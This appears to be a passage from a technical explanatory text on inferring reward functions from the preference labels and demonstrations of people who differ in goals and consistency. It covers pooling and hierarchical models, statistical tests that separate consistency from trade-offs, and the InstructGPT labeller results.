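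Knowing which labels came from the same person helps. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, suppose each labeller judges the same pair twice and forgets the first answer. They choose A both times in 48.5 per cent of cases. If everyone had a probability of 0.65, they would do so in only 42.3 per cent. Shirali and colleagues use this kind of excess to estimate how much people vary and to correct the pooled estimate. For this example, their formula gives a mean reward difference of 0.93, much closer to the true value of 0.90 than the pooled estimate of 0.62. They also show how to estimate the excess from a model trained on pairs of labels by the same person.

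If the analyst knows each labeller's type, the cases where the two types agree give the exact average. Suppose one labeller from each half judges the same pair. They both choose A with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and both choose B with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so when they agree, the odds are 6 to 1 in favour of A. The logarithm of 6 is 1.79, and half of that is the average, 0.90. But this method discards the 58 per cent of cases in which they disagree.

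Shirali and colleagues tested this idea on a language model with three simulated types of labeller, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward learned from agreements matched the true average's ranking of answers in 93.9 per cent of test cases, compared with 89.6 per cent for standard pooling. Pooling did only moderately worse, despite large differences between the types. The size of the error depends on the population, and an analyst can't tell from anonymous labels which kind of population produced them.

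### Between one reward and separate rewards

An analyst with labels or demonstrations from identified people could fit a separate reward to each person, but each person usually supplies too little data. Several models share some information between people and let the rest vary. The table shows what each model allows, where the subscript i refers to one person.

| Model | Reward weights | Consistency |
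|---|---|---|
| Full pooling | w for everyone | Same for everyone |
| Scale-only pooling | w for everyone | β_i |
| Expertise estimation | w + ε_i | β_i |
| Hierarchical model | w_i, drawn from a common distribution | β_i, drawn from a common distribution |
| Mixture of types | One of K sets of weights | Usually the same for everyone |
| Shared task plus personal strategy | w₀ + α_i w̃_i | Same for everyone |
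| Separate fits | w_i | Absorbed into the size of w_i |

Scale-only pooling fits one trade-off direction for everyone and a consistency β for each person, choosing the values that make the labels most probable. The analyst has to fix the overall scale, for instance by setting the average β to 1. If people have judged several kinds of pair, the data can show that they don't share a direction. The method also assumes that a high β reflects care rather than strong feeling, and the data can't test that assumption.

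In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) extend this idea to people with different weights. Their method, IRLEED, addresses a limit of full pooling. They show that because standard inverse reinforcement learning matches the demonstrators' average feature totals, the policy it learns earns exactly their average reward, and so copies their shortcomings along with their skills.

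IRLEED gives each demonstrator a personal deviation ε_i from the shared weights and a consistency β_i. It starts with a guess, computes the policy that each demonstrator would follow under that guess, and compares the policy's feature totals with the demonstrator's. If a demonstrator collected more of some feature than predicted, the method raises the weight on that feature in both the shared reward and that person's deviation. More consistent demonstrators have more influence on the shared reward. The method also lowers β_i if the predicted policy scores higher than the demonstrator under that person's own estimated reward, and raises β_i if the policy scores lower, then repeats these steps.

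The labels don't determine how IRLEED should divide each person's weights between the shared reward and that person's deviation. Suppose two labellers have weights of (2, 1) and (1, 1), where the first weight is for accuracy. The shared weights could be (1.5, 1), with deviations of 0.5 in opposite directions. They could also be (2, 1), in which case the first labeller has no deviation and the second undervalues accuracy. Both descriptions predict the same labels. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the shared reward could be zero, with each person's whole reward in their deviation. They discourage this with a penalty on large deviations, which in this example favours (1.5, 1). The "true" reward is then roughly the average person's reward, and it includes any bias that everyone shares.

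In their grid simulations, Beliaev and Pedarsani drew each demonstrator's deviation at random around zero, so the demonstrators had no shared bias. IRLEED's policies earned 30.3 per cent more on average in these simulations than those from standard pooling. In the video game Space Invaders, IRLEED scored 910 after training on computer and human play together, and 768 with computer play alone. But the human recordings differed from the simulator in colours and sampling rate, so the personal terms may reflect differences in recording rather than in goals or skill. Beliaev and Pedarsani checked the recovered rewards only in the grids.

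A hierarchical model treats each person's weights as a draw from a population and estimates the population along with the weights. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf do this with a sampling algorithm that proposes a population, draws a reward and a consistency for each person from it, and calculates how probable each person's demonstration would be. The algorithm repeats this many times and counts a proposal more heavily the more probable it makes the full set of demonstrations.

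The effect is to pull each person's estimate towards the group, especially when that person supplied little data. In the simplest case, where people's true values and the sampling errors both follow normal distributions, the estimate for one person is

(τ² × own estimate + s² × group mean) / (τ² + s²)

where τ is the spread of true values between people and s is the typical sampling error. Suppose a labeller's own data give an accuracy-to-brevity ratio of 1, the group mean is 2, and τ and s are both 0.5. The estimate is then 1.5. With four times as many labels, s falls to 0.25 and the estimate moves to 1.2.

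This works well if people vary around a common centre. If they form two opposed groups, a model with a single centre pulls its estimates for both towards a middle position that nobody holds. Plenty of data on each person would reveal the groups, but no amount of data can correct the prior where several rewards fit the behaviour equally well. In the original office task, for example, the model would give Ana, Ben and Cara the same estimate on average.

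Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also found it hard to justify a particular formula for how rewards turn into actions. In their alternative, the analyst specifies how close to optimal the demonstrators are likely to be, and the method favours rewards under which the demonstrations are about that good. The analyst therefore assumes the size of people's errors instead of their form, but the demonstrations can't confirm that assumption either.

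A mixture model works better when people fall into distinct camps. It assumes K types of person, each with its own weights. Fitting it usually alternates between calculating how likely each person is to belong to each type and refitting each type's weights, counting each person's labels in proportion to that probability. Suppose one type chooses A with probability 0.9 and an equally common type chooses it with probability 0.4. A labeller who chooses A in 8 of 10 such comparisons has a 0.95 probability of belonging to the first type, but one who chooses it in 6 of 10 has a probability of only 0.09. After a single choice of A, the probability is 0.69, so the model needs several labels from each person.

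The analyst has to choose the number of types, K, and assume that the types differ in what they want. But if the model gave everyone the same β, careful and careless labellers who want the same trade-offs would also appear as two types. Shirali and colleagues point out that one mixture method for language models is not guaranteed to find the right types, and that identifying them requires additional assumptions.

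### A shared task with personal styles

People may also agree on the main objective and differ in how they like to achieve it. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, give the example of tennis players who all want to win but prefer different styles of play. They model each reward as

R_i = R₀ + α_i R̃_i

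where R₀ is the shared task reward, R̃_i is the reward for a particular strategy, and α_i is a number the analyst chooses in advance. Their method trains one network for R₀ and one for each strategy, using an adversarial method like those in the previous section. A penalty on the size of the strategy rewards encourages the shared network to learn whatever the strategies have in common.

In simulations, the learned task reward correlated with the true one at 0.998 for balancing a pole and 0.943 for a one-legged robot. A standard method that pooled all the strategies reached correlations of 0.51 and 0.89. However, the researchers had created the demonstrators by adding a reward for distinctive behaviour to the task reward, so the demonstrators' rewards had exactly the form that the tested method assumes.

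They also asked ten people to guide a robot arm by hand to return table tennis balls. After training on these demonstrations, the robot hit 83 per cent of the balls fed to it. The learned task reward averaged 1.48 for successful returns and 1.28 for versions the researchers had edited to look like failures, but there was no true reward to compare it with. Every participant was told to demonstrate the same three strokes, so the strategies were assigned techniques rather than personal preferences. The experiment therefore did not test whether the method can separate one person's goal from another's.

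The model assumes that every demonstrator is nearly optimal at the shared task and that the analyst knows which strategy each one used. Even if both assumptions hold, the model offers no way to check whether it has separated the task from the strategy correctly. If every player avoids tiring strokes, for example, the model counts saving effort as part of the task.

IRLEED's deviations have almost the same mathematical form as Chen and colleagues' strategy rewards. Beliaev and Pedarsani treat a personal difference as an error to filter out, while Chen and colleagues treat it as a legitimate preference. The data cannot show which interpretation is right, so the choice depends on how the analyst wants to use the shared reward.

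### Keeping every reward that fits

Another approach keeps a set of possible rewards instead of a single estimate. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ask the analyst to state how far each demonstrator might fall short of the best possible performance. For each person, the method keeps every reward under which the shortfall is within that limit. The intersection of these sets contains the rewards compatible with everyone, and adding a demonstrator can shrink it but not enlarge it.

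This makes it possible to combine demonstrations from people with different gaps in their skills. In one simulation, up to 20 demonstrators crossed a grid with 20 shortcuts, and each knew only one of them. The researchers measured how far the best route fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. With the new method, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20. With a standard pooled method it barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550, because any given shortcut was missing from most of the demonstrations.

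All the simulated demonstrators had the same goal, and the basic method cannot detect when real people's goals differ. A reward that is equal everywhere fits every demonstrator, so the intersection of the sets of rewards that fit each one is never empty, even for people with opposite goals. Kim and colleagues suggest excluding such uninformative rewards with extra constraints, for example one based on knowing that one demonstrator performs better than another.

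The method also depends on the stated limits, because a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward and one that is too loose excludes very little. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that analysts may not know suitable limits, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance. To train an agent, the analyst still has to pick one reward from the set. Kim and colleagues recommend the one that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a baseline policy known to be worse.

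### Two cultural groups in one cooking game

These models describe how people might differ, but they don't show whether people given the same objective actually do. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 190 White and 110 Latino adults in the United States who played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Players had 60 seconds to cook and deliver as many onion soups as possible on their own side of a kitchen. Each soup took three onions and earned 10 points.

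In the first and third rounds, the participant had the easier side, where the onions were close to the stove. The other cook had to walk further and called for help whenever it passed the bridge between the two sides empty-handed. Participants could leave onions on the bridge, but this took time away from their own soups. They didn't know that a computer controlled the other cook. In the second round, the two cooks swapped sides, and the computer shared onions with a randomly chosen half of the participants.

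In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. This difference was statistically significant (F = 11.81, p < 0.001), but the differences in later rounds were not. Oliveira and colleagues then inferred one reward for each group. Both rewards had a high value for onions in the player's own pot, which matches the assigned objective. The Latino group's reward had higher values than the White group's for an onion on the bridge and for the other cook holding an onion.

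When the researchers applied the rewards to six new kitchen layouts, the Latino group's reward favoured sharing more in every one. They also adapted the rewards to a game about donating money, in which the agent with the Latino group's reward donated more often. No people played the donation game, so this result shows how the inferred rewards generalise but not whether they predict what people would do.

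Anyone who cared only about their own soups would have shared nothing, so the sharing suggests that some participants in both groups wanted something besides points. The instructions told them to cook soups but did not forbid helping. Labellers are in a similar position when they are told to reward accuracy and brevity but not how to weigh one against the other.

It is less clear that the groups differed in how much they valued helping. The researchers didn't ask what participants believed about the other cook, and some may have thought they were supposed to cooperate. The measure also depends on skill, because it divides onions shared by soups delivered. A player who shares one onion scores 0.14 after delivering seven soups but 0.25 after delivering four. The inferred rewards cannot settle these questions, because the algorithm computed them from the same behaviour.

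Participants' pay also didn't depend on how many soups they delivered, so they lost no money by helping. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups. Gender and political leaning were also related to how participants behaved, and researchers cannot randomly assign people to a cultural group.

The second round provides stronger causal evidence because chance determined who received help. Participants who had received help shared significantly more in the third round than in the first (F = 26.89, p < 0.0001), while the others showed no significant change (F = 0.61, p = 0.44). Being helped therefore changed how people played under the same scoring rule. They may have come to care more about the other cook, or they may have learned that players were expected to share.

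The group averages also hide most of the variation between individuals. The standard deviations were 0.28 for Latino participants and 0.21 for White participants, larger than the averages. The reported F value implies that group membership accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in first-round sharing. Fitting one reward per group therefore pools people who behaved very differently, and the study gives more reason to doubt that members of a group share a reward than to think each group has its own.

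## Statistical comparisons between people, and what each result shows

Two people's estimated weights always differ a little by chance, so an analyst needs a statistical test to tell whether their rewards differ. Testing the weights one by one is misleading because only the product βw can be estimated from the labels, so someone who answers less consistently gets smaller estimates for every weight.

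Suppose Gita and Hugo each label 700 pairs of answers, and an analyst fits a Bradley–Terry model to each person's labels. The answers vary in four features, which the analyst divides by their standard deviations to put the weights on similar scales. Each weight has a standard error of about 0.08.

| Feature | Gita's weight | Hugo's weight | Hugo's as a share of Gita's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
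| Brevity | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Politeness | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Sources cited | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Hugo's weight on correct facts is about half of Gita's, and the gap is 3.7 times its standard error. But all of Hugo's weights are lower than Gita's, so he may share her trade-offs and follow them less closely, rather than care half as much about accuracy.

### The two-step test

In 1993, Swait and Louviere proposed a way to separate these explanations in discrete-choice modelling, the study of how people choose between products, journeys or policies. Researchers in that field call β the "scale" and the reward weights "tastes".

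The analyst fits three models to the same labels: separate fits for each person, scale-only pooling and full pooling. Each fit has a log-likelihood, which is higher when the model makes the observed labels more probable. A restricted model cannot fit better than the model it restricts. If the restriction is true and there are plenty of labels, twice the drop in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of parameters the restriction removes.

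*Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) describes how to fit scale-only pooling with ordinary software. The analyst multiplies all of Hugo's feature differences by a number μ, adds his data to Gita's and fits one set of weights to the combined data. The analyst repeats this for other values of μ and keeps the one that gives the highest log-likelihood. That value, about 0.57 here, is Hugo's consistency relative to Gita's.

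With G people and K features, scale-only pooling has K + G − 1 parameters, made up of K shared weights and a relative consistency for each person except the one who sets the scale.

| Model | Parameters | For G = 2 and K = 4 | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fits | GK | 8 | −867.7 |
| Scale-only pooling | K + G − 1 | 5 | −869.9 |
| Full pooling | K | 4 | −876.3 |

Step one tests whether people share a trade-off direction by comparing scale-only pooling with separate fits. The test has GK − (K + G − 1) = (G − 1)(K − 1) degrees of freedom, which is 3 here. The statistic is 2 × (869.9 − 867.7) = 4.4, below the 5 per cent critical value of 7.81, so the labels do not show that Gita and Hugo make different trade-offs.

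Step two compares full pooling with scale-only pooling, to test whether people are equally consistent. The test has G − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 1 here. The statistic is 2 × (876.3 − 869.9) = 12.8, well above the critical value of 3.84, so Gita and Hugo differ in consistency. Hugo may be more careless than Gita or may care less about all four features, and an estimate of β can't distinguish the two.

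An analyst who skipped scale-only pooling and tested full equality at once would get a test statistic of 17.2, above the critical value of 9.49 for 4 degrees of freedom. The analyst could easily misread this as a difference in goals, although most of the 17.2 comes from a difference in consistency. The mistake seems to be common. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation* cites a review finding that most studies of differences in health preferences did not allow for differences in scale.

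Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, found the same pattern in real data. They asked 52 members of Chilean fishing organisations to pick the most and least important reasons not to monitor their fishing grounds. A test of full equality between the two kinds of choice gave 22.82, above the critical value of 12.59, which on its own would suggest that people had changed their minds between the two questions. Step one gave 6.39, below the critical value of 11.07, and people were about 0.37 times as consistent when picking the least important reason as when picking the most important.

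If step one rejects a shared direction, step two is meaningless, because there is no common set of weights for people to follow more or less closely. *Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* reports a survey in South Africa and Zimbabwe where the test rejected shared preferences (test statistic 44.47, p < 0.01), so the researchers modelled the two countries separately.

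### When different people pass step one

With only one feature, step one has no degrees of freedom, because each person has a single weight and a suitable β can turn any positive weight into any other. An analyst can detect a difference in goals only if the weights differ in sign. For example, an analyst who records only the length of each answer can learn from the labels that one person wants longer answers and another wants shorter ones.

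This depends on keeping β positive. If β can be negative, as in the crowdworker model from the first section, two people with exactly opposite weights will pass step one no matter how many features there are.

People who choose at random can also pass the test. Davis and colleagues studied 318 people's choices between schemes to offset damage to marine wildlife, and separated out 68 who seemed to have chosen at random. The step-one statistic was 8.34, below the critical value of 9.49, so the 68 appeared to share everyone else's trade-offs. But the model set their relative consistency to about 0.00000002, which in effect made all their weights zero. Before comparing people, an analyst should check that each person's own weights differ from zero, and the weights for these 68 did not differ significantly from zero (p = 0.14).

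Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Davis and colleagues simulated two groups of 5,000 people who each made one choice. The first group had weights of (0.5, −0.5, 2, −2). The second had larger random errors and weights of (0, 0, 1, −1), which means its members didn't care about the first two features. Step one did not detect this difference, giving a statistic of 0.02 against a critical value of 7.81.

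The main reason was a lack of data. If the second group had shared the first group's trade-offs, its estimated weight on the first feature would have been about 0.03 instead of 0. The standard error, calculated from the reported fit, was roughly 0.06, twice the gap the test needed to detect. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting every group's relative consistency along with its rescaled weights, so that readers can see which weights are too uncertain to interpret.

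An analyst can also compare the ratios between weights directly, which shows which trade-off differs. If two weights have independent standard errors s₁ and s₂, the ratio r = w₁/w₂ has a standard error of approximately

√(s₁² + r²s₂²) / |w₂|

Statisticians call this the delta method. Gita's ratio of brevity to correct facts is 0.63, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.86. Hugo's is 0.87, with an interval from 0.32 to 1.41. He may care about brevity anywhere from a third as much as facts to considerably more than facts. Step one found no difference between him and Gita partly because his labels provide so little information about his trade-offs.

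*Understanding the Impact of Different Modes of Information Provision on Preferences* used ratios in this way to compare people who learned about newborn screening from an animation with people who read a leaflet. Testing the difference between two ratios is better than checking whether their intervals overlap, because intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. Two intervals of equal width that only just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. Ratios become unreliable if the weight in the denominator is close to zero.

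Rejecting a shared direction does not show that people have different goals either. The ratios can also change because people differ in foresight, knowledge or how they judge, or because a group mixes careful and careless people. Differences in the questions can also change the ratios. Louviere and colleagues warn in the *Journal of Choice Modelling* that people who receive different sets of comparisons may seem to differ in sensitivity to a feature or in consistency.

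### Separating consistency from goals in a population

The two-step test estimates a separate β for each named person or group. Many studies have too few choices per person for this, and instead use hierarchical models, which this field calls random-coefficient models. Some also treat each person's consistency as random, and analysts have used them to work out how much of the variation comes from consistency and how much from goals.

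Hess and Rose argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that choices cannot separate variation in people's consistency, β, from variation in their weights, w. Choices depend only on the product βw, so even unlimited data show only how that product varies across people. Suppose there are two features, and both the weights and the consistencies follow lognormal distributions, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. The choices then determine three quantities, which are the variances of log βw₁ and log βw₂ and the covariance between them. A model with a separate random consistency has four unknowns because it adds the variance of log β, so one always remains free.

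For example, labellers 1 and 3 from the first section had estimated weights of (2, 1) and (1, 1). Labeller 3 may be as consistent as labeller 1 but care half as much about accuracy. Or labeller 3 may be half as consistent, care equally about accuracy and care twice as much about brevity.

Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, offer evidence on the other side. In their model, person n's weight on feature k is roughly

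σₙw_k + uₙ_k

where σₙ scales all of that person's weights together and uₙ_k is the person's own deviation on that feature. They compared this model, a simpler one in which only σₙ varies, and a standard one in which only the deviations vary. In all ten of their datasets, two criteria that penalise extra parameters preferred a model with σₙ to the standard one. Models with σₙ were better at describing people who choose almost at random, and people who decide almost entirely on one feature.

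Hess and Rose reply that such models fit better because they allow the weights a more flexible distribution. They tested this on data from 2,197 people in Denmark, who made 17,020 choices between faster and cheaper routes. When the weights followed normal distributions, adding a random consistency raised the log-likelihood by 307, a large gain for one parameter. Multiplying normal weights by a lognormal consistency changes the shape of their distribution. When the weights instead followed correlated lognormal distributions, they stayed lognormal after the multiplication, and adding a random consistency raised the log-likelihood by only 3. The models with and without random consistency are formally equivalent in this case, and Hess and Rose attribute such differences to simulation error.

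This is strong evidence that a better fit from the generalised model does not measure differences in consistency. Hess and Train (2017) add that a random-coefficient model whose weights can correlate freely already allows for such differences, and that most versions of the generalised model are restricted forms of it. The generalised model may still be a good choice for prediction.

Despite the objection, an analyst can still learn whether people make different trade-offs. If people differ only in consistency, their weights rise and fall together in exact proportion. Scarpa and colleagues, quoted by Hess and Rose, point out that if the weights are less than perfectly correlated, the trade-offs must vary too. In the Danish data, the reported estimates imply a correlation of about 0.75 between the logarithms of people's sensitivities to time and cost. Someone one standard deviation above the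 median valued an hour at 4.7 times the median amount. These figures assume lognormal distributions, but the analyst can calculate them without separating consistency from goals.

Hess and Rose also say that their argument doesn't apply to models that link consistency to measured characteristics of people, but they warn that in these models, differences in goals can still appear as differences in consistency. The two-step test likewise assigns each β to a known person, and its first step tests only ratios, which don't depend on β.

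An analyst can build the ratios into the model from the start. In transport and environmental research, where one feature is usually a price, this is known as working in willingness-to-pay space. For labels that trade correct facts against brevity, the log-odds that person i prefers A to B become

cᵢ(Δbrevity + vᵢ Δfacts)

where vᵢ is the number of hundreds of words that one correct fact is worth to person i, and cᵢ is the person's weight on brevity multiplied by their consistency. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, shows that for people with fixed weights, this is the same model as before in different notation. The fit is identical, and so are the estimated ratios and their standard errors. If everyone has the same vᵢ, people differ only in cᵢ, which is scale-only pooling.

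The choice of notation matters once the weights are random, because analysts often assume that the quantities vary independently. If cᵢ and vᵢ are independent, people who care more about brevity also tend to care more about facts. If the two original weights are instead independent and lognormal, these people tend to value a fact at fewer words. Either assumption can create an apparent pattern in people's goals. Hess shows that when the weights are lognormal, letting the quantities correlate freely removes the difference between the two versions.

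### Testing for variation among many people

To test many people at once, the analyst keeps the same notation but lets each person have their own cᵢ, assumes that the vᵢ follow a normal distribution with variance τ², and tests whether τ² is zero. If it is, everyone shares a trade-off direction.

Letting cᵢ vary between people is important. *Estimating preferences for a dermatology consultation using Best-Worst Scaling* warns that most published random-effects models assume constant error variance, which can badly bias the estimated variation between people if the assumption is wrong. People who share a goal but differ in consistency would then appear to have different goals.

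The usual critical value is also wrong for this test, because a variance cannot be negative. If everyone has the same vᵢ, people's estimates vary less than expected from sampling error in about half of all samples, and the best-fitting τ² and the test statistic are then both zero. In the other half, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with 1 degree of freedom. The correct 5 per cent critical value is therefore 2.71, which this distribution exceeds 10 per cent of the time, instead of 3.84. A statistic of 3.2 has a p-value of 0.074 by the usual rule but 0.037 after the correction, so an analyst who used the usual rule could miss a real difference in goals.

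With more than two features, there are several ratios and variances, and the correct distribution of the test statistic is more complicated. A simple solution is to simulate many sets of labels from the fitted scale-only model, repeat the test on each, and count how often the statistic is at least as large as the one from the real labels. The same method helps when each person supplies too few labels for the chi-squared approximation to be accurate.

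A variance test is good at detecting small differences spread across many people, because it adds only one parameter for each ratio. It is worse at detecting one unusual person among 20, and it doesn't identify who differs from whom.

### Predicting one person from another

A different kind of test uses one person's reward to predict another person's labels. The analyst takes the trade-off direction from the first person, estimates only β from some of the second person's labels, and predicts the rest. The benchmark is how well the second person's own reward predicts the same labels.

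No reward can predict perfectly if people don't always give the same answer to the same question. To estimate the ceiling, the analyst can show each person some pairs twice. Let q be the difference between the probabilities of a person's two possible answers, so that q is 0.6 for someone who picks one answer 80 per cent of the time. If the two responses are independent, they match with a probability equal to the average of (1 + q²)/2. The best possible prediction is correct with a probability equal to the average of (1 + q)/2. Because q lies between 0 and 1, the ceiling must lie between

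a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

where a is the share of repeated pairs on which the person gives the same answer.

Suppose labeller 3 judges pairs in which answer A has one more correct fact than B and is longer by 0 to 400 words, with every difference equally likely. Labeller 3 would repeat 66 per cent of their answers if asked again, so the ceiling on prediction accuracy is between 66 and 78 per cent. Labeller 3's own reward predicts 74 per cent of their answers correctly, which is the true ceiling. Labeller 1's reward predicts 68 per cent of them correctly, although labeller 1 values a fact at twice as many words as labeller 3 does.

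Labeller 1's reward predicts labeller 3's answers with an accuracy only six percentage points below the true ceiling, despite a large difference in goals, because the two labellers prefer the same answer in three quarters of the pairs. An analyst who took the repeat rate of 66 per cent as the ceiling would think that labeller 1's reward could not be improved on. In pairs where the extra fact adds between 100 and 200 words, labeller 3's own reward predicts 62 per cent of labeller 3's answers and labeller 1's predicts only 38 per cent. Cross-prediction is therefore most informative on pairs where the two rewards favour different answers.

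A reward direction estimated from thousands of another person's labels can predict someone's labels better than one estimated from 50 of their own, even if the two people want different things. For a fair comparison, the analyst should estimate both directions from the same number of labels.

### Repeated labels and repeated tests

These tests treat labels as independent, so they can greatly overstate the evidence when they aren't. Suppose Gita and Hugo had each seen every pair twice and repeated their first answers from memory. The second set of labels would add no information, but counting it would double every log-likelihood. The test statistic in step one would rise from 4.4 to 8.8, above the critical value of 7.81. Spacing the repeats far apart reduces this problem, as does using them only to estimate the ceiling.

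Labels in a comparison between groups are usually not independent, because two labels from one person tend to be more alike than labels from two people. If each person supplies m labels and the correlation between labels from the same person is ρ, the effective number of labels is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For example, if ten people supply 50 labels each and the correlation is 0.05, the 500 labels estimate the group's average only about as precisely as 145 independent labels would. The analyst can adjust the standard errors for this clustering. The analyst can also randomly reassign people between the groups many times, keeping each person's labels together, and count how often the reassigned groups give a statistic at least as large as the real one.

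Twenty people form 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs. Even if all 20 shared a trade-off direction, testing every pair at the 5 per cent level would produce 9.5 false differences on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent level by 190, which keeps the chance of any false difference to at most 5 per cent. With four features, this raises the critical value for each pair from 7.81 to about 19.1, so many real differences would go undetected.

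It is usually better to begin with one test of all 20 people. With four features, this test has 19 × 3 = 57 degrees of freedom and a critical value of 75.6. If it rejects a shared direction, the analyst can compare each person with the other 19 combined, which takes only 20 tests, each with a critical value of about 14.3.

Pairwise tests are also a poor way to sort people into groups. Gita may not differ significantly from Hugo, and Hugo may not differ significantly from a third labeller, even though Gita and the third labeller differ significantly from each other. The mixture models in the previous section are better suited to finding groups.

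### Showing that people agree

None of the tests so far can show that people share a goal. With few enough labels, almost any two people will pass step one. In an equivalence test, the analyst states how large a difference would matter and concludes that people are equivalent only if the data rule out a difference that large.

Choosing the margin is the hard part. A difference of 0.2 between two weights means little in itself, so it is better to base the margin on how the reward will be used. An analyst who wants to predict labels can use a difference in choice probability, while one who wants to train a system can use regret, the loss to one person if the system follows another person's reward. These measures can lead to different conclusions. When answer A is 50 words longer, labeller 1 chooses it 82 per cent of the time and labeller 2 chooses it 68 per cent of the time, but neither loses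 anything if the system follows the other's reward, because they share a trade-off direction.

In the pairs where an extra fact adds between 0 and 400 words, suppose one labeller values a fact at 100t words and another at 100s words. A system that follows the second labeller's reward chooses wrongly for the first only when the extra length is between these two values. The average regret per pair, in hundreds of words, is

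(s − t)²/8

For labellers 1 and 3 this is 0.125, so labeller 3 would lose the equivalent of 12.5 words per pair. If the analyst decides that a loss of 5 words is acceptable, the two values must be within 63 words of each other. Two people count as equivalent at the 5 per cent level if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within this margin. The interval is 90 per cent because the analyst runs two tests at the 5 per cent level, one against each end of the margin.

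| Estimated difference | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 30 | −39 to 79 | −29 to 69 | Neither different nor equivalent |
| 20 words | 15 | −9 to 49 | −5 to 45 | Equivalent |
| 30 words | 10 | 10 to 50 | 14 to 46 | Different, but equivalent |
| 100 words | 15 | 71 to 129 | 75 to 125 | Different and not equivalent |

The top row describes many small studies, which can show neither a difference nor agreement. In the third row, the labellers differ, but too little to matter for this purpose. The analyst has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because a wide enough margin would make any two people count as equivalent.

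With many features, the analyst can calculate the regret directly from the two sets of estimated weights, repeat the calculation on many random resamples of the labels, and check whether at least 95 per cent of the results fall below the margin. This approach tends to overstate disagreement because regret cannot be negative, so sampling error makes it positive even between two people with identical goals. The analyst can roughly estimate the size of this effect by splitting one person's labels in half and calculating the regret between the halves.

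The table below sets out how to read the main patterns of results.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A test of full equality fails, with no further tests | People differ in trade-offs, consistency or both | Which of these differs |
| Step one finds no difference, step two does | People differ in consistency, or in how strongly they care about everything | Whether there were enough labels to detect different trade-offs |
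| Neither step finds a difference | The labels are compatible with full pooling | Whether people agree closely enough to pool them |
| Step one finds a difference | People's estimated trade-offs differ | Whether the cause is goals, foresight, knowledge, way of judging or different questions |
| Someone's own weights do not differ from zero | Their labels reveal no trade-off direction | Whether they chose at random, or cared about features that the analyst left out |
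| The ratios vary across a population | At least some people make different trade-offs | Who differs, and whether people form distinct groups |
| Adding a random consistency improves the fit | The weights need a more flexible distribution | Whether people differ in consistency at all |
| One person's reward predicts another's labels almost up to the ceiling | Either reward will do for predicting labels on pairs like these | Whether the two would disagree on other pairs |
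| An equivalence test succeeds | One inferred reward can serve both people in this task, within the stated margin | Whether different goals and different choice models cancel out, and whether the agreement holds in other tasks |

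## What existing labels and human-AI interaction records show

AI developers have collected many labels, but few datasets allow the tests in the previous section, which need identifiable people to judge the same pairs, ideally more than once. Most published results instead give how often people agree or how accurately one reward predicts a whole group's judgments, and both figures are easy to misread.

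### The InstructGPT test

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a family of language models, on human labels. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. To test whether the reward reflected only the people who had supplied the labels, the researchers split the labellers into five groups. They trained a reward model, a network that scores answers, on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this with each group as the test group. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6 per cent of preferences in the held-out groups, compared with 72.4 per cent for the labellers they were trained on.

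Predictions therefore carried over well to new labellers from the same workforce. But they could carry over just as well if labellers wanted different things, because each group is likely to contain a similar mix of people. Suppose 84 per cent of labellers always prefer the more detailed of two answers, and the other 16 per cent always prefer the shorter one. A reward trained on any large group of them favours detail. On average, it predicts 84 per cent of the labels in both that group and a new one, even though 16 per cent of labellers want the opposite of what it recommends.

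The rate of agreement between labellers is just as ambiguous. Ouyang and colleagues' training labellers agreed 72.6 per cent of the time. The imaginary labellers above would agree 73 per cent of the time. Labellers who all shared one reward, and each picked the better answer 84 per cent of the time, would agree at the same rate. Asking each labeller the same question repeatedly would distinguish the two cases, because only the labellers with fixed opposite tastes would always repeat their answer.

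The variance between people in the probability of choosing a given answer is half the difference between the repeat rate and the agreement rate. If the InstructGPT labellers repeated 85 per cent of their own labels, for example, that probability would have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points across labellers.

OpenAI also selected its labellers partly by how often their judgements agreed with its researchers' on a screening test, with a soft cutoff at 75 per cent. Those who passed received training and detailed instructions, and could ask questions in a shared chat room. These steps would make their labels more alike, even if they personally wanted different things.

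Screening can't fully explain this agreement, because a separate group of labellers who had not taken the screening test agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time. They also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labellers. But this was an easy comparison, since labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85 per cent of the time. When one answer is better in almost every respect, people will choose it even if they weigh those respects very differently.

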